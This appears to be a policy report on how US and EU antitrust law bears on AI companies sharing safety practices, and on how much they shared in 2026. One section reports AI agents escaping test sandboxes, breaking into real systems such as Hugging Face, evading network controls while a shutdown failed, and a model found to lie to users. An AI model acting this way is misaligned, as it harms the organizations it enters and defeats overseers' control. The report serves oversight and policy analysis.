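The Commission raised no concerns about the car makers' standard design for the opening of the AdBlue tank or their discussions of AdBlue quality standards. A common format for AI incident reports would be like that standard design, while a promise that nobody's classifier would stop more than 90 percent of attacks would be like the car makers' agreement on the tanks. AI companies that set a common safety standard should therefore leave every member free to exceed it and to advertise that it does.

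### What guidance do companies have?

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had not issued any by July. Several of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted to bring back the old "safe harbors", conditions under which companies could expect the agencies not to challenge them.

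The leading AI companies probably lost less than this suggests. One of the old safe harbors covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, and the largest developers might well exceed that combined share. Another covered research if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. It might have helped a pair of developers, but it would have been harder to use for a project that included nearly all of them. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies reasoned, which was useful to everyone.

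The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats is more relevant to safety practices. It covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, costs or business plans. Details of a jailbreak fit that description quite well. A Mondaq article on the autumn dispute describes the statement as a useful model for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, but not for coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases.

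A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department used such a letter to clear an electricity research institute's plan to exchange information about cyberattacks. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too long when a new attack is spreading. But the companies could ask in advance for one letter covering a whole sharing scheme, rather than one for each warning.

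A 1984 law on joint research also gives partial protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The law suits planned joint projects, such as a library of test questions, better than informal exchanges, such as a phone call between two engineers.

In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering new guidance on AI safety. It had apparently issued none by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the specialists it surveyed opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance or faster review letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the specialists or give exact numbers, so its survey is only a rough guide to expert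 opinion. One specialist warned the agencies against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, because the 1978 decision may forbid it. New guidance could therefore reduce the legal risk of sharing safety practices but do little to protect a joint slowdown.

### How much does the law hold companies back?

According to Just Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. His account suggests that members have cooperated less against distillation than some news reports implied.

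People who helped develop the proposal for an exemption wrote the Just Security article, so they have an interest in making the legal obstacle look large. A company that wants to keep a safeguard to itself can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says an exemption would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

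Developers have a commercial reason to fight distillation together, so if they still hold back from cooperating on it, their fear of competition law is probably genuine. That fear is a much less convincing explanation when a company withholds something that would mainly help a rival.

The government has sent mixed signals. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said in April 2026 that he was open to "creative solutions" but also wanted to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He wouldn't comment on whether AI companies could work together against copying.

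### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down while safety research caught up. He suggested that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and acknowledged that this might require the government to mediate or waive antitrust rules. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. However, OpenAI reportedly maintains that no waiver is needed.

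Reports differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Even a short waiver could have broad effects if it let the leading companies agree on how fast to develop their products.

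Current and former officials, including Ferguson, were mostly sceptical of the request for an exemption, according to Mondaq. Woodward thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said the law already covered dangerous products and made no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on safety and security is already legal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request a ruse.

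Much of this disagreement arises because the participants are discussing different kinds of cooperation. Kanter and Woodward are probably right that companies can already share warnings and run joint tests. Amodei is right that agreements to limit development are legally risky. Ferguson's worry applies mainly to these agreements, because slowing every company also protects whichever is ahead. It applies much less to sharing a list of jailbreaks, provided that smaller developers can get the list too.

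The dispute also reached the courts on 18 September, when a proposed class action named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google as defendants. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group, which a judge must first approve. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, antitrust plaintiffs have to present facts that suggest competitors actually made an agreement, not just that they behaved alike. Four chief executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement, but private messages about who would slow down and when could be strong evidence. Even if the suit fails, reassurance from the Justice Department isn't enough for companies, because officials can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

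Government encouragement doesn't exempt companies from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Companies that signed the White House accord can't assume that a president's approval makes every agreement between them legal.

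AI companies have two legally safer ways to cooperate. Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals, so Anthropic and OpenAI can jointly ask Congress to limit the speed of development. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the government would have to be willing to sponsor and supervise the agreement, and President Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI down.

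### The Schiff–Banks bill

Two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would allow some of what he wanted. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) contains two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand.

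The bill covers six kinds of risk: theft or misuse of AI by countries such as China, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, and unauthorized access. It would not normally cover methods for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in a chatbot's users or for reducing discrimination. Companies could still share those methods under existing law, but without the bill's extra protection.

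The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. They would also need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for anything else. The first exemption doesn't allow them to fix prices, divide up markets, organize boycotts or exchange information about prices and costs.

The second exemption has weaker safeguards. Companies must tell the Justice Department about a planned delay, but they don't need its approval, and there is no waiting period or maximum length. The notice stays secret, so a smaller competitor might not learn that the leaders had agreed on a delay. The department could ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies couldn't prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall. But if three developers met the conditions and sincerely agreed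 to a two-year delay that made AI slightly safer and much more expensive, the department would have no clear way to stop it.

A related House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would have given the authorities more power. It required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have sought an injunction if it determined that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they were sincere. This version would deal better with the two-year delay, but companies would be less certain that their agreement could continue.

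Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill. According to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill modelled it on the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, which Congress has extended only until 11 December 2026.

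Congress would do better to separate the two exemptions. The first would mostly confirm what is already legal, with little harm to competition, and would help companies defend against private lawsuits. The second would allow agreements that are probably illegal now, so it should require at least prior approval, a time limit and some public record.

### How European rules differ

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress. To qualify, an agreement must give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition only as much as necessary, and leave the companies still competing. Companies therefore have a little more room to defend an agreement on safety grounds than they have in an American court.

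EU rules also exempt many joint research projects between competitors with a combined market share of at most 25 percent. Felstead notes that the regulation favors partners with complementary skills or assets, such as two developers that are good at finding different flaws. For common standards, the Commission's 2023 guidelines recommend open participation, transparent procedures and freedom not to use the standard.

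Under the same guidelines, an agreement's broad benefits to society can count in its favor, but only if the affected customers make up a substantial part of the people who gain. The guidance mainly concerns sustainability, and it hasn't been tested on an AI catastrophe. American developers also sell in Europe, so an exemption from Congress wouldn't protect them from EU fines.

### What is clearly allowed and what is doubtful

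The table gives the likely position under current US law.

| What the companies do | Likely position | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety practice, or pause a model on their own | Clearly legal | A private understanding that rivals will do the same |
| Lobby together for a safety law | Clearly legal | Using the meetings to agree on a slowdown in the meantime |
| Warn each other about jailbreaks, attacks and technical causes of incidents | Legal if they leave out business plans | Exchanging prices, customer details or release dates |
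| Test each other's models or do safety research together | Very probably legal | Promising not to do better work independently |
| Adopt a common, voluntary test | Probably legal | Designing it to exclude a rival, or refusing to deal with those that fail |
| Agree on a threshold for release | Seriously doubtful | Giving buyers no benefit beyond the restriction itself |
| Agree to slow development | Probably illegal without an exemption | Having no joint project that the slowdown supports |

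Nearly all the safety practices companies could usefully share belong in the first five rows. A developer that keeps a jailbreak or an incident procedure from its rivals can't claim that the law forbids sharing it, though it can fairly say that its lawyers want clearer guidance. The release threshold is the hardest case, because a common test does much less good if every company can ignore a bad result. At present, companies that want a common threshold would be safest asking a legislature to set it.

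## Have AI companies kept sharing under commercial pressure?

Competition law lets AI companies share nearly all of their safety practices, so how much they share is mostly their choice. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made an important safety commitment depend on what their rivals do. Both have given outside researchers more access to their internal work, but the widest access came only after their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

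### Commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its safety framework. It applies when another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) then allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

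OpenAI's reason is that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous and would limit how much its own safeguards could help. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks, a rival's stop 60 percent, and an attacker can try both models. If every attack that gets past OpenAI's safeguards also gets past the rival's, 40 percent of attacks succeed on at least one model. OpenAI could relax its safeguards to stop only 70 percent, and the total would still be 40 percent, because every attack it let through would have worked on the rival's model anyway.

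But if the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the share of attacks that succeed against at least one model is 1 − 0.95 × 0.60, or 43 percent, and it rises to 58 percent if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. So OpenAI can't tell whether relaxing is harmless without knowing which attacks defeat the rival's model. The rival is the best source of that information, but it has less reason to help if OpenAI might respond by lowering its safeguards.

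Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the clause. Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions and that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, thought that race was already speeding up. Their quoted remarks don't address the clause's conditions, which on paper prevent OpenAI from simply matching a careless rival. But OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the conditions hold, on the advice of an internal safety group. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's judgment when it has the most to gain from relaxing its safety requirements.

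OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards at least once. In September 2026 it judged that its model Astra had reached the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra computing power, which is a considerable burden. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may not last.

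In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a firmer promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the new condition is hardest to meet when the leading companies are close together, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted this condition and none had a clear lead, none would pause.

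Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to particular risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them. She was objecting to OpenAI's changes, but her objection also applies to Anthropic's.

Both companies held models back later in 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed that it was good at lying to users, according to the law firm Fladgate's summary of the month, *AI Round-Up* (2026). Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own recent pauses when they called for stricter rules. So a company can still pause on its own without an unconditional pledge, but its rivals can't count on it to do so, which makes pausing riskier for them.

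### What openness scores leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks each developer against 100 indicators of what it tells the public. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the indicators and companies added to the index that year.

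For one indicator, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* cites OpenAI's statement that its o3 model learned from public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. The report notes that this statement describes some methods but leaves the exact ones unclear.

A developer could raise its score on the index a long way without sharing any safeguard, by disclosing information such as where its training data came from. That information matters a great deal to copyright holders but less to a rival trying to stop misuse. The index also covers only what companies tell the public, so a developer that privately sent rivals the fix for a jailbreak would gain no points.

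In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on their safety work, using public documents and a survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI each got a D. These grades predate the incidents of 2026 and the index's summer 2026 edition.

One weakness of such grades is that a panel can't easily judge outside testing when a company won't name its testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the outside organizations that had tested its o3 model, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. Another company said it preferred not to identify its evaluators, who might have done excellent tests under a strict confidentiality agreement or hardly any testing at all. A single letter grade also combines so many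 things that it can't show whether a company shares more with its rivals than it did a year earlier.

Neither index counts unpublished research, which outsiders hear about mainly from staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave other companies time to fix the flaws before publication.

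The newspaper's account is good evidence that publishing became harder, but interviews with a few researchers can't show how many safety papers the new rules stopped. They also don't show whether Google DeepMind told OpenAI about the weaknesses privately, which would have protected ChatGPT's users almost as well as publishing them.

### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Developers test whether an agent can hack by giving it invented targets inside a closed computing environment called a sandbox. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed by the end of September 2026 that models had got out of their sandboxes, and some of the models had entered real systems.

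The timeline below draws on Fladgate's summary, OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack, and news agency accounts, chiefly from Anadolu Agency, Reuters and the Press Trust of India. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

| Company | What happened | When | When the company knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during security tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
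| OpenAI | An agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | Unclear | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI said later that month that its agents were responsible |
| OpenAI | Agents reached US government websites | Summer | Unclear | Late September |
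| Anthropic | A fourth break-in | Unclear | Unclear | Early September |
| OpenAI | An agent in training got past network controls and contacted an outside service | 20 September | Unclear, but OpenAI stopped the training run | By 25 September |
| Google | A model got out of its test environment | Unclear | Unclear | By the end of September |
| Meta | A model got out of its test environment | Unclear | Unclear | By the end of September |

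These are only the cases that became public. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Most were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

The table has no column for when rivals learned, because there is no public record of a company warning its competitors before it told everyone else. Companies may well have warned each other privately, for example through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange, since all four are members. Business Today reports that Sam Altman hinted at private conversations with other AI leaders. Kitson describes direct cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that was several weeks old in mid-September, so it probably began after the attack on Hugging Face.

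### Could earlier warnings have prevented later cases?

Anthropic's first known break-in happened at least a month before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. But Anthropic apparently didn't find its cases until after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it couldn't have warned its rivals in April that a supposedly closed test had let a model out. With that warning, OpenAI could have checked its own tests. A shared monitoring routine that raised an alarm whenever a test contacted the outside world would have helped more in April than a promise to exchange incident reports.

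The events of late July are better evidence for sharing. Within ten days of OpenAI discovering what its agents had done, it had made its part in the attack public, and Anthropic had reported three break-ins of its own. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. If so, it helped a rival find a fault that had gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the Medicare case in June might have started that search several weeks earlier. If anyone at OpenAI knew about the case then, publishing it might also have led the company to tighten its tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

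However, knowing about an accident doesn't guarantee that a company will prevent the next one. OpenAI had known about the Hugging Face attack for two months, in more detail than any rival could have given it, when one of its agents got past network controls on 20 September. Fladgate also reports that an automatic shutdown failed that day, and that the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it.

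All four companies had also received a more general warning before the Hugging Face attack. Early in 2026 they gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing its findings. The warning was too general, though, for engineers to work out which connection to close.

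A contractor that works for several developers could give more specific warnings. Irregular, a security-testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs, could fill this role. OpenAI listed it among its outside testers in 2025, and it has also worked on security tests for Anthropic. But such a firm could make the same mistake for two clients. Developers that share a contractor should therefore agree in advance that it may describe faults in test environments to all of them.

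### The reports on Hugging Face

In late August, OpenAI and researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published separate accounts of the attack on the same day. The outside researchers found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Rivals could read how the agents had behaved and check whether their own monitoring would have caught them. OpenAI gained little commercially from letting outsiders describe its worst known failure, although staying silent would have hurt it too once Hugging Face had reported the attack.

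The outside researchers first got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one researcher described as often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. (Mother Jones's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported these limits.) Their report is a useful account of what happened, but six days wasn't enough to establish that OpenAI had found every similar case.

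### Did the companies let evaluators in?

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By early December, the two companies had made different amounts of progress on these pledges.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
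| Widest access | Six METR staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records, depending on the assessment |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | An agreed scope for each evaluator, no access to staff messages on Slack, and restricted contact with employees |
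| Publication | METR can publish without approval and publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

The Anthropic column comes from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and most of the OpenAI column comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By mid-October, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator. SecureBio, which had the lowest of three planned levels of access, still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

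OpenAI has started serious outside assessments but hasn't provided the access Altman promised. The agreements it announced on 16 November are short pilots. Transluce has six weeks to check whether OpenAI's own behavior tests are good enough, and eight more weeks are planned for early 2027. A team of six at Apollo has four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. thezvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

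The restriction on contact with staff is the hardest to defend. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to speak under those conditions. Pilots, by contrast, trusted NASA's reporting system partly because their names never reached the regulator.

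OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the work, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. All of this is reasonable for a first attempt. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from its pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". They may resent OpenAI, but they knew its dealings with evaluators well, and the published terms support their complaint about access.

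Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's owner, Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's position looks stronger because it had already judged, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

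### How much reached the public

METR spent August to October reviewing how fast Anthropic was improving its models, in a project separate from the embedded evaluations. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

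Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company withheld details because they were commercially sensitive and because they could have shown other developers how to speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second is a legitimate reason for secrecy, because faster development everywhere would leave less time for safety work. But either reason would have led Anthropic to remove the same passages, so an outsider can't tell which one drove the decision. Publishing the main finding also isn't strong evidence that Anthropic was open against its own interest, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose research is accelerating.

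Anthropic also became less open with the British government that autumn. It chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. Fewer tests would leave the institute with less to pass on to other developers.

Google and Meta made no pledge as specific as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, on outside scrutiny, the White House accord commits them only to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Earlier in the year, both had let METR examine their most capable internal models without having publicly promised to do so. But neither had offered evaluators a lasting place inside the company or the right to publish what they found there without approval.
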